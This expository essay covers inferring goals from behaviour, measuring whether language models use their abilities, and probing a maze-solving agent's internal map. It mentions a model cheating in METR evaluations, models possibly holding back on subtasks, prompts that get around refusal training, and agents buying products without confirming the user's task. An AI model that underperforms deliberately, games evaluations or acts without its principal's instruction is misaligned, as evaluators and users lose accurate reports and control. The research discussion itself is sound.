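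None of these signs is conclusive, and an agent that gets only one attempt may show none of them. Each is evidence because it is more likely if the agent has one goal than if it has another. An observer who can estimate how much more likely it is can calculate how strongly to believe that the agent has each goal.

### Inverse planning

Planning starts from a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. *Inverse planning* starts from the actions and works out which goal would have led to them, using Bayes' rule:

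P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the *prior*, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing the agent act. P(actions | goal) is the *likelihood*, the probability that an agent with this goal would act as this one did. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each goal, then divides each result by the sum of the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

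Suppose a woman faces two locked doors, A and B, and an observer thinks she is equally likely to want to go through either. She tries a key in door A, it doesn't turn, and she goes to fetch another. The observer estimates that 30% of people who wanted to go through A would do this, since many people mix up their keys, but only 1% of people who wanted B would, because they would have to mistake A for B. Multiplying each estimate by the initial probability of 0.5 gives 0.15 for A and 0.005 for B, so the probability that she wants A is 0.15/0.155, or about 97%.

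She hasn't opened anything, but the observer has learned nearly as much from her failure as they would have from her success. The conclusion depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is 30 to 1, so it holds even though most people who wanted A would have done something else.

The prior can outweigh this evidence. If A is a broom cupboard that only one visitor in a hundred wants, the two products are 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.003 and 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and the probability that she wants A is about 23%.

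The observer also has to consider the right goals, because the calculation only compares the ones he includes. She might be a caretaker testing which keys fit which locks. If he gives this a prior of 10%, splits the rest equally between the doors, and thinks a caretaker is as likely to do what she did as someone who wants A, the probabilities become 80% for A, 3% for B and 18% for testing the keys (101% in total because of rounding). When a key finally turns, he can separate the two leading explanations by watching whether she goes through the door, as someone who wants A would.

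Now suppose the observer assumes that people plan perfectly and know which key fits which lock. A person like that would never put the wrong key in door A, whichever door she wanted. Both likelihoods are zero, and so is their total, so he can't divide by it to calculate the probability of each goal. He can infer nothing, although any passerby could see that she is trying to get through door A. To infer a goal from an unsuccessful attempt, he has to assume that people sometimes fail.

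### Allowing for mistakes

The most common way to do this is to assume that the agent chooses noisily, so that better actions are more probable but worse ones remain possible:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for the goal)

The number β represents how reliably the agent picks the better action. If β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, the agent approaches a perfect planner. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used this kind of model in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), and its predictions closely matched people's judgements about where a figure moving through a maze was heading.

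Noisy choice handles slips well, but it does badly when an agent makes one mistake and then acts on it for some time. Suppose the locked door is at the east end of a long corridor, next to a coffee machine, and the door's key hangs at the west end. The woman wants to go through the door but sets off without thinking about the key and has taken ten steps east. The observer initially thought there was a 99% chance that she wanted to go through the door and a 1% chance that she wanted coffee.

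Since she needs the key first, each step east leaves her with two more steps to go than a step west would. If the value of an action is minus the number of steps still to go, and β is 1, then in the model her probability of stepping east each time is 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. The probability of ten such steps in a row is about 6 in 10 billion. Someone who wanted coffee would step east 88% of the time, and the probability of ten steps east in a row would be 28%. The observer therefore becomes almost certain that she wants coffee.

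This is the wrong lesson, because she didn't make ten mistakes. If the observer allows a 5% chance that someone who wants to go through the door will forget the key and walk straight there, the ten steps are no longer surprising. The door now gets 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 and coffee gets 0.01, so he should still be about 83% sure that she wants to go through the door.

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020) built this idea into a general method. They model an agent that looks ahead only a limited distance, acts on the best partial plan it has found, and plans again when that plan runs out. To infer the agent's goal, their program keeps many hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a plan, and gives more weight to those whose plans fit the agent's next action.

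In one puzzle, an agent has to collect a gem behind locked doors, and each key works only once. It uses its only key on the nearest door and gets stuck. A perfect planner that wanted that gem would have fetched a second key first, but a planner that didn't look far enough ahead could easily have done what the agent did. The program can therefore identify the gem that the agent failed to reach. Across several kinds of puzzle, it inferred goals from failed, wandering and efficient attempts more accurately than methods based on noisy choice did.

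Some of the same researchers then compared models like this with human judgements in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary et al., 2021). Their model allowed for agents that plan badly, confuse their goal with a similar one, or carry out an action wrongly. They asked people to infer goals in a gem puzzle and a block-stacking task, and the model explained people's answers better than the alternatives did. This suggests that people also allow for several kinds of mistake.

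### Limited knowledge and inaccurate beliefs

An agent that plans well can still fail because of what it doesn't know. *Goal-directedness*, a forum post, discusses a wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water. An observer who judges each possible goal only by how well it predicts the wasp's behavior would favor "it wants to be in the trap" over "it wants sugar", because the wasp ends up in the trap. By the same reasoning, the observer would infer that a chess player who usually loses to a stronger opponent is trying to lose.

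The post's solution is to explain behaviour by a goal together with the agent's constraints. It divides these constraints into imperfect reasoning, limited knowledge and inaccurate beliefs. The weak chess player wants to win but can search only a few moves ahead. A player in a dice game may reason perfectly but be unable to see the other players' dice. An inaccurate belief can be as simple as treating two things as different when they are the same. In the post's example, a chess program has memorized how to win from a certain position but distinguishes between its two knights, which are interchangeable under the rules. If it reaches the position with the other knight, it may not recognize that it already knows how to win.

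An agent's sensible behaviour can also look strange when the agent can't tell things apart. Suppose sweet berries are worth +2 to an animal and poisonous ones −100, and it can't distinguish them. If more than about one berry in fifty is poisonous, eating berries does more harm than good on average, so the animal should avoid them all. An observer who can see the difference may wrongly conclude that the animal doesn't like sweet berries.

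Stopping, one of the four cues, gives another way to judge whether the wasp wanted to be in the trap. If it did, it would have no reason to look for a way out. If it spends the next hour flying against the walls, that is evidence that being in the trap was never its goal.

But constraints can make it too easy to explain an agent's behavior. An observer who can attribute any false belief to an agent can make almost any goal fit. For example, he could claim that the woman at door A wants to go through door B but thinks door A is door B. The post therefore penalizes explanations for the complexity of the false beliefs they attribute to the agent. This is sensible, but simplicity alone provably can't solve the problem.

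### Separating goals from errors in planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, treat an agent's behaviour as the result of a *reward function* and a *planner*. The reward function represents what the agent wants by giving a value to each outcome. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour, with whatever mistakes the agent is prone to. An observer sees only the behaviour and must infer both. They prove that if the observer makes no assumptions about the planner, he can pair the behaviour with any reward function.

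The woman with the keys may want to go through door A and be careless about her keys. But these accounts fit her behaviour equally well:

- She plans perfectly, and all she wants is to put that key in that lock and then go and fetch another.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly those things, and her planner always picks the worst action for what she wants.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces these movements whatever her reward function is.

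Watching her for longer doesn't help, because an observer can construct similar accounts of everything she will ever do and of what she would do in situations that never arise.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer cannot rule out these contrived accounts by preferring the simplest one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given reward function and planner. Each contrived account adds only a few lines to a program that reproduces the woman's behaviour, so all of them are about as simple as an account can be. The ordinary account has to specify both what she wants and how she goes wrong, so it contains more information than her behaviour does, and they argue that it is likely to be longer.

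So the observer needs assumptions that don't come from the behaviour. In the example of the two doors, the likelihood for door B was only 1% because the observer assumed that people usually go to the door they want. If he had assumed that people who want B are as likely to go to A as people who want A, both likelihoods would have been 30%, and he would have learned nothing about which door she wanted.

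An observer might plausibly assume that agents generally do better than chance at getting what they want. This rules out the planner that always picks the worst action, and it is reasonable for animals, since one that reliably did the opposite of what it needed would soon die. He might also assume that an agent makes similar kinds of mistakes whatever its goal. He could then study its mistakes when he already knows the goal. For example, he could offer the woman £50 to open door A, see how often she brings the wrong key, and use that figure when he doesn't know which door she wants to open. He would still be assuming that she wants the £50. He can also use what people say about their aims, but only if he assumes that they are usually honest and know what their aims are.

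The objection is therefore correct, but it does little damage to everyday judgements about people. Observers have long experience of forgetting keys and misjudging distances themselves, and they can be fairly confident that other people make similar mistakes for similar reasons. (Some philosophers draw a stronger conclusion, that an agent's goals are partly relative to whoever is interpreting it.)

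The objection is more serious for learned systems, because observers know much less about how such systems fail. A person who can write a complicated program can almost certainly copy a list of file names, but a language model that can write the program may be unable to copy the list. An observer who used likelihoods based on people would then mistake the model's inability for unwillingness.

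## Measuring whether a language model uses the abilities it has

A model's success rate doesn't show what the model is able to do, and an evaluator who doesn't know that is more likely to mistake inability for unwillingness. For example, two models might each answer 60 out of 100 arithmetic questions correctly. The first gets the remaining 40 wrong because it can't multiply large numbers. The second can multiply large numbers, but it answers long questions with a rough guess. Only the first is doing its best, and to tell them apart, an evaluator also needs to know how well each model would do if it tried.

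### What a model would do if it tried

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt to language models the old idea that people are able to do what they would succeed in doing if they tried. On their account, a model is able to do something if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". The conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method for picking each word of the reply.

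This definition includes "reliably" to rule out luck, since a program that picks words at random will occasionally produce a correct answer. It includes "some set of conditions" because a badly worded prompt can hide an ability, just as an expert on vases may fail to spot a forgery in a dark room.

The word "tries" is included because a model can get the right answer while doing something else. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the reply "57" is correct but doesn't show that the model can add. This also happens in real tests. BERT, an early language model, scored well at judging whether one statement follows from others, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples that researchers wrote to make those shortcuts give the wrong answer.

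In Harding and Sharadin's sense, a model is trying to do something if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing that thing. They don't mind whether this deserves the name "trying". They suggest testing for it by changing the input:

- The output should change when the researcher changes something that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24.
- It should stay the same when she changes something that doesn't matter, such as writing "plus" instead of "+".

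The model that was following the instruction to output 57 fails the first condition. Neither condition requires a correct answer, so a model can try and fail.

Taken literally, these conditions are not quite enough. A model that multiplied the numbers would also respond to a change of number and ignore a change of wording, so it would count as trying to add. The researcher could find this out by replacing 23 + 34 with 20 + 37. The sum is still 57, but the product falls from 782 to 740, so only a model that was adding would repeat its answer. Harding and Sharadin recommend looking for changes of this kind, on which rival explanations disagree. (The news that a lever now works the bolt of the safe, while the keypad works only the light, was a change of the same kind.)

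One proposed way to evaluate an ability is to ask the model many questions under several sets of conditions and discard every output where it wasn't trying. The model has the ability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds in the remaining outputs.

This helps explain what happens when developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think this training mostly leaves the model's abilities intact and makes it try less often. Their evidence is that a little further training can undo the effect and that some prompts get around it. But if the training worked so well that no prompt could make the model try, they think we would want to say it had lost the ability, even if trying would still lead to success.

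Discarding outputs can also make a model look more able than it is. Imagine a model that adds correctly on 40 sums out of 100 and answers "0" to the other 60, which are harder. A researcher discards those 60 answers because they don't depend on the numbers. By her count, the model succeeded on every sum it tried, so she may conclude that it can add. METR had a similar problem when it discarded the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, but their test can't show whether the model answered "0" because the sums were too hard or because it wasn't making an effort.

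Defining trying as using one's abilities is circular if an ability is whatever a model achieves when it tries. A model that answered "0" to every sum could be able to add but not trying, or trying but unable to add, and each description would fit both definitions. Harding and Sharadin avoid this circularity because their test for trying doesn't mention ability. Anyone who wants to measure effort by comparing performance with ability needs another way to find out what the ability is.

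### Comparing performance with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, estimate a model's abilities from its performance on small parts of a task. They then ask how much of that ability it uses in the whole task. This is *capability-conditioned goal-directedness*, which they define as follows:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (full-capability performance − random performance)

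All three quantities are averages. Random performance is what an agent would achieve by choosing actions at random, and full-capability performance is the most that an agent with the model's abilities could achieve. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, 0 means it performs at chance, and a negative score means it does worse. A score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated the model's abilities.

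Say two agents each have to build the tallest tower they can from two of four blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, with every height equally likely, so the total height averages 15 cm for two blocks picked at random and 17 cm for the two tallest.

The first agent could measure the blocks accurately enough to reach 17.0 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm, so its score is (16.2 − 15.0)/(17.0 − 15.0) = 0.6. The second agent is so bad at measuring that it could reach at most 15.8 cm, and it does, so its score is (15.8 − 15.0)/(15.8 − 15.0) = 1. The second agent scores higher despite building shorter towers because only it is doing its best.

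Subtracting the random performance makes a large difference. Without the subtraction, the first agent would score 16.2/17.0, or 95%, but an agent choosing blocks at random would score 88%.

### The block-building experiments

Everitt and colleagues used four tasks, each with three, four or five blocks. The models worked entirely in text, giving commands such as "measure a" or "stack a on b".

- *Information gathering.* The model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring as many blocks as it likes, as often as it likes.
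- *Cognitive effort.* The researchers give the model the heights and ask it to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. With five blocks, there are 15 ways to divide them.
- *Plan and execute.* The problem is the same, but the model has to build the towers with individual moves. Each move has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each update has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
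- *Combined.* This is a version of the third task in which the model also has to measure the blocks.

The measurements are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so repeating them helps. If one block is 9 cm tall and another is 8 cm, measuring each once will make the shorter one look taller about 20% of the time. Averaging nine measurements of each reduces this to less than 1%.

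To estimate full-capability performance on the first task, Everitt and colleagues asked each model only to work out the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made similar errors but always used its estimates sensibly. In each repetition, they took the true block heights from a real run, added one of the recorded errors to each, and picked the two blocks that then seemed tallest. Full-capability performance was the average true height of these pairs over 10,000 repetitions. The other tasks required more subtasks, such as listing possible arrangements, calculating their heights and building a specified arrangement.

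The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. They left out the occasional run in which a model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps.

Every model measured each block significantly fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Fewer measurements can be enough, because a builder doesn't need to know the exact height of a block that is obviously short. In one run, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once each, remeasured only the two that looked tallest, and built the best possible tower. But most models did not arrange the blocks optimally with fewer measurements. In a run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and noted that it should probably take several measurements. It then wrote "However, for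 now, I'll proceed" and built towers that weren't the best possible.

No model clearly scored 1 on the information-gathering or combined tasks, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that the researchers couldn't be certain they fell short.

The models' goal-directedness scores often differed from their performance. No model performed perfectly on the plan-and-execute task, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high scores because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the other models on the full task, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

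Language models often do worse with longer text, which could also explain their low scores on the larger tasks. Everitt and colleagues checked this by taking the three Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, although Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes didn't. Text length therefore doesn't seem to be the main explanation, at least for the other two.

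The researchers also tried to change a model's effort directly. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the information-gathering task and told it either to "really go for it" or that "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". It built taller towers with the first message and shorter ones with the second, especially with five blocks. Neither message contains instructions for building a tower, so the difference is probably not one of ability. However, the second message may have led the model to think the user didn't care about the result, and a model that builds carelessly for that reason isn't necessarily unmotivated. Even with the encouraging message, the model still performed far below its estimated full capability.

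In another experiment, the models had to build a tower from 15 blocks, but the tower fell when it reached a certain height. They could then give up or start again. Models with higher goal-directedness scores were generally more inclined to rebuild, but the three Gemini models, out of eight tested, did not fit this pattern. A model may also rebuild because it is stuck repeating itself rather than because it is committed to the goal.

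The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. This is some evidence that the score measures a general feature of each model, but all the tasks involved blocks. Everitt and colleagues say that a convincing test would need hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

The models they tested are also old now. They tried some models trained to reason at length before answering, but these kept inventing the environment's replies. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a different method, in which an agent has to reach goals on a grid. The agent's behaviour varied systematically with the task's difficulty and was robust to changes unrelated to the goal. This resembles what Harding and Sharadin's two conditions require, but irrelevant features that looked like goals still biased the agent. These results support the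 idea that a language model can be goal-directed to some degree, but they don't show whether newer models would score closer to 1 on the block tasks.

### How the score can mislead

The most serious problem is that a model may also hold back on the subtasks. If the first agent in the example is careless even when measuring is all it has to do, the researchers will underestimate its ability. They might calculate that it could reach only 16.4 cm, and its score would then be 1.2/1.4, or about 0.86, instead of 0.6. If it is as careless when only measuring as it is in the full task, they will calculate that it could reach 16.2 cm and give it a perfect score.

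Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones. They think their results support this because the models did worse on the larger tasks, and the length of the text didn't explain the difference. But this shows only that the models used less of their ability on the larger tasks. The models could have been using less than their full ability on the small tasks too.

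One of their own findings makes this more likely. They treated the number of measurements a model took in the height-estimation subtask as a separate indicator of goal-directedness, and it mostly agreed with their main scores. If some models stop measuring early because they are less goal-directed, their errors on that subtask don't depend only on what they can do. The scores of the least goal-directed models are probably too high.

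Harding and Sharadin's account suggests a partial remedy: test each subtask under many conditions and use the model's best results. The researchers could, for example, try the encouraging message or give the model a little extra training on measuring blocks. This would not catch a model that held back under all these conditions, but it would make the estimate of its abilities less dependent on a single prompt.

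The score can also be too low, because a model that is good at every subtask may not understand how to combine them. Everitt and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that they nearly always had the right approach. But on three of the four tasks, all the models needed a hint before they reliably understood that their first idea for dividing the blocks might not be the best. Without the hint, the researchers could have mistaken this lack of understanding for a lack of effort.

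A low score may also mean that the model has a second goal. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. Suppose the first agent needs 8 measurements to reach 16.2 cm and 40 to reach 17.0 cm, and avoiding one measurement is worth as much to it as 0.05 cm of tower. The other 32 measurements would add 0.8 cm, but avoiding them is worth 1.6 cm to the agent, so it does better to stop after 8. It scores 0.6 for height alone, even though it is fully using its abilities to pursue a combination of height and brevity.

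The score of 0.6 still correctly measures how far the agent uses its abilities for the stated goal. A user who wants a tall tower has reason to care about this, especially since the instructions put no limit on the number of measurements. But it does not follow that the agent lacks motivation in general. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about people and animals, which always weigh an explicit goal against background goals such as saving energy. The tennis player did the same when she used her weaker hand to make the match closer.

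Finally, the score doesn't work for impossible tasks. If the task is to build a 25 cm tower from two blocks at most 10 cm tall, and only success counts, then actual, random and full-capability performance are all zero, so the score is 0/0, which is undefined. Definitions of best-effort strategies have a similar problem, because every strategy qualifies as best-effort when none can succeed.

Scores are also unreliable on tasks that are nearly impossible for a particular model. If its full-capability performance is 15.1 cm, only 0.1 cm above random, luck that raises its average from 15.0 to 15.2 cm will raise its score from 0 to 2. The researchers could give partial credit for getting close, but that would measure how well the model pursues an easier goal.

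### Agents that act without a task

An agent can also get a good score while largely ignoring its instructions. A model given blocks and a command for stacking them may well build a tower whatever the user asked for. Before claiming that the model's behaviour shows it is pursuing the stated task, an evaluator should check what it does without one.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind AGENTABSTAIN, tested five models in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*. They used three simulated environments: ALFWorld, where agents do household chores; ScienceWorld, where they carry out school science experiments; and WebShop, an online shop. They took 400 situations from partly completed tasks and replaced each task description with "xxxx". The model could still see the earlier actions, the current situation and the available actions. The instructions allowed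 it to act or ask a question, and the researchers collected ten responses to each situation.

These are the percentages of responses in which the models acted without asking what the task was:

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
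| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

The models were generally more likely to act when there was an obvious next step, such as putting a book on a shelf after picking it up and walking there. In ALFWorld situations like this, GPT-5.6 Sol acted 99.7% of the time, compared with 28.9% when the choice of what to do was still open. In ScienceWorld, its figures were 60.2% and 1.8%. The smaller Qwen3-8B acted more than 90% of the time in both kinds of ALFWorld situation.

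Some of this behaviour may be reasonable. If an agent had picked up a plate, washed it and carried it to a cupboard, a sensible person would guess that the plate belongs in the cupboard. A model that guessed the same would be applying a kind of inverse planning to its own past behaviour. Also, some actions, like looking at an object, are harmless ways to learn more. So the results don't show that the models had no goal, or that they would ignore a task if given one.

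But a wrong guess can be expensive, and asking was easy. In half of the WebShop situations, the agent had already selected every visible option for a product, so the obvious next step was to buy it. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in all 500 of its responses to these situations, although nothing in them confirmed that the product was what the user wanted.

Some models acted even though they acknowledged that they were missing the task. In the ALFWorld situations with an obvious next step, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged this in 91% of the responses where it acted, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 5 out of 1,037.

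Liu and colleagues also had the models carry out whole tasks from the beginning with part of the description missing or contradictory. The models could ask for the missing information, but in 82% of these runs they never did. The flawed descriptions hardly affected GPT-5.6 Sol's performance in ALFWorld, where a description like "kettle shelf" is enough to work out the chore. In ScienceWorld, its success rate fell from 84% with the full description to 52%. It asked no questions in 59 of the 62 runs that failed only when the description was incomplete. In at least some of those 59, it chose a box for its answer without having the rule for choosing one.

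The control affects how much an observer can learn from success. Suppose he thinks a model is equally likely to be following an instruction to put a book on a shelf or just doing what its surroundings suggest. A model that follows the instruction puts the book there 95% of the time. Seeing the book on the shelf should raise his estimate that the model is following the instruction from 50% to only 54% if the surroundings alone would lead it to put the book there 80% of the time, but to 77% if they would do so 29% of the time.

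Evaluators could use the same control in the block experiments. A model given blocks but no task might measure each block once and stack two tall ones, reaching 15.9 cm on average. If this average replaced random performance as the baseline, the first agent's score would be (16.2 − 15.9)/(17.0 − 15.9), or about 0.27. Most of what looked like pursuit of the task would then be what the agent does with blocks even without a task.

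A stricter test changes the model's task so that the obvious next step is wrong. Liu and colleagues built 458 such cases and tested seven smaller models on them before and during training on recorded runs. Before training, the models repeated the old, unsuitable action in at most 10% of their responses in any environment, so they usually weren't just continuing the old sequence. By the end of training, this rate had risen in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment, reaching 55% for one model in ALFWorld. The initial rates may have been low partly because the untrained models hadn't learned how to act in these environments, but the rates also rose in the same 20 combinations between an early stage of training and the end.

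The researchers suggest that this happens because a model can often predict the next action in a recorded run from the actions before it, without checking the task. Training it to restate the task first did not solve the problem. In one case, Qwen3-8B correctly wrote that it had to put two cellphones in a safe, but it then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

Liu and colleagues had more success with another method, which penalized a model during training if the recorded response became less dependent on the task description than it had been at the start. On unfamiliar kinds of task, this raised Qwen3-8B's average success rate from 42.5% to 47.6%. The improvement is modest and comes from only three training runs with each method, but it suggests that the model could already have done some of the tasks it was failing if its responses had depended more on the task descriptions.

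## Looking inside a model for the goal it pursues

Suppose a visitor to a building turns left, although the exit is on the right. Turning left was a sensible way of trying to leave if she believes the exit is on the left, but if she knows where it is, she was probably doing something else. An observer usually has to guess what she believes. With a language model, researchers can record everything that happens inside it while it chooses an action. In principle, they could use these recordings to find out whether a failed action made sense given how the model represented its situation, but it is difficult to work out what the recordings mean.

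### Decoding a map of a maze

A language model passes text through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word or part of a word. A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to predict some fact from the activations alone. They collect activations from many cases where they know the fact, train the probe on some of those cases, and test it on the rest. If the probe does well on the new cases, the activations contain information about that fact.

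In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues used probes to study an agent on a grid. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model that anyone can run and inspect. It had to reach a goal square by the shortest route in mazes ranging from 7×7 to 15×15 squares. Before each move it received the whole maze as text, including the goal and its own position, so it didn't need to explore or remember anything. It could then reason in words before choosing a direction.

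The researchers trained a probe on activations from just before this reasoning began to predict whether a given square was a wall, an open space, the goal or the agent's position. Applying the probe to every square produced a decoded map of the maze, with about 70% of the squares classified correctly (75.7% in the 11×11 mazes, where it did best). A simpler probe that could only add up weighted activations classified 39.1% correctly in the same mazes.

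The decoded maps were blurred, with the probe often marking several neighbouring squares as the goal or the agent. Its best guess for each was still less than two steps from the true position on average, even in the largest mazes. Some of the accuracy was easy to achieve because walls surround the mazes, and in an 11×11 maze 40 of the 121 squares are on the edge. A probe that received only the coordinates of each square would have shown how much the activations contributed, but Arghal and colleagues don't report one.

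The researchers then checked whether each of the model's moves that was not on a shortest route in the real maze would have been on one in the decoded maze. On average, 57.9% of these wrong moves would have been. The figure depended heavily on wall density. At a density of 0 the maze is completely open, and at 1 it has no loops, so only one route leads to the goal.

| Density of walls | Moves optimal in the real maze | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
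|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | no wrong moves |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate or fuzzy representations of the maze, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, can explain a substantial fraction of the failures. On this reading, the model is like the visitor who turns left because she thinks the exit is there.

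### What a random map would explain

A decoded map could also make a wrong move look sensible by luck. If the goal is above the agent and to its right in an open grid, moving up and moving right are both optimal. If the two are in the same row or column, only one move is optimal. When the agent and the goal are at random positions in an open area of 13×13 squares, they share a row or column one time in seven, so an average of 13/7 moves out of four are optimal, or about 46%. Nearly half of all wrong moves would therefore look sensible on a map with random positions.

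A map that placed the agent correctly but the goal at random would explain fewer of the wrong moves. If the agent moves up when the goal is below it, the map explains the move only if its random goal is above the agent. Ignoring ties, the agent, the real goal and the random goal have three equally likely vertical orders in which the real goal is below the agent. The random goal is above the agent in only one of these, so the map explains about a third of such moves. The same reasoning applies to an agent that goes the wrong way along a corridor.

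These estimates are rough, but they change how the table should be read. The 37.4% for mazes without loops is barely more than a third, so it is hardly evidence that the model was following a mistaken map. The 82.4% and 88.4% for mazes with few walls are much better evidence, although the model made few mistakes in those mazes.

Even those figures need a stricter baseline, because the decoded maps usually put the goal close to its real position. If the goal is directly to the agent's right and the agent moves up, a map that places the goal one row too high makes the move look optimal. The researchers could have randomly shifted the goal and the agent in the real maze by the probe's typical error, then counted how many wrong moves became optimal. They report no baseline of either kind, so it is unclear how much of the 57.9% is due to chance.

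The model's moves also give us reason to doubt that it was using the decoded map. If it were, its moves should fit that map better than they fit the real maze, but on average 86.9% were optimal in the real maze and 82.5% on the decoded map. We can use the published figures to estimate how often a move was optimal in only one of the two. In the 7×7 mazes, about 8.6% of moves were optimal only in the real maze, and about 1.3% only on the decoded map. In the 15×15 mazes, the two percentages were almost equal, at about 13% each.

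Arghal and colleagues suggest that this is because they reduced each blurred map to a single position for the goal and another for the agent. When they considered three, five or ten candidate positions instead, the decoded maps fitted the moves better than the real maze did. However, more candidates make a good fit easier. If a move only has to suit one candidate, and each candidate independently explains a third of wrong moves, three would explain 70% of them and ten would explain 98%. Real candidates cluster together, so the effect is smaller, but the comparison again needs a baseline.

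The timing could also matter, because the maps came from before the model's reasoning, and the model could still refer to the text of the maze while it reasoned. After the reasoning, the probe's accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%, while a different probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, up from 41.5%. The model may have started with a vague impression of the maze and corrected it before moving.

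### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even an accurate probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate this with Othello-GPT, a small model that other researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A probe could tell from the model's activations which squares were black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But perhaps the activations only stored the list of moves, and the probe had learned the rules and used them to reconstruct the board.

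Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds in its activations by changing those activations and checking whether the model's output changes. When researchers edited Othello-GPT's activations so that the probe decoded a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. This is good evidence that the model was using the board information to predict moves.

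The same kind of test on the maze agent was much less successful. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7×7 mazes that differed only in the position of the goal or the agent, and chose pairs where the best moves were different and the model got both right. They then copied activations from one run into the other, a method called *patching*. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once always did. (It wasn't simply disrupting the model, because in 144 runs where both mazes had the same best move, the move never changed.)

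But copying every layer doesn't show that the model relied on the information the probe had read. According to the main text of the paper, the copying worked only at the words describing the maze or at the last point before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the description is almost the same as showing it the other maze, and replacing everything just before the answer is almost the same as giving it the other answer. The model may still have relied on the information the probe had read, since that information could be spread across many layers.

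The study shows that the model's activations contain rough information about the maze, and suggests that some of its mistakes are consistent with this information. It does not yet show that the model made those mistakes because it represented the maze incorrectly.

### The useless key

A decoded map could show only what an agent believes, so Arghal and colleagues had to assume that the agent wanted to reach the goal square before they could conclude that a move was sensible. Another of their experiments suggests that something else also influenced the agent.

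Some mazes had a key and a locked door. When the door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. In a later test, the mazes still had the key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

A third set of mazes had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in matching mazes with no key, but with about 100 runs of each kind, the difference is only about four runs. The researchers don't report how often the model took the same route when the key wasn't there, so it might have preferred that route anyway.

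They conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in its instructions. The model may instead have mistakenly expected a door, since its instructions explained at length how keys and doors work. A probe that could detect doors might distinguish these explanations, but the one they used on the ordinary mazes had no category for doors or keys.

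If the model was drawn to the key, it is not obvious whether we should say it had a second goal or that something distracted it from its only one. Philosophers disagree about whether there has to be an answer.

### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

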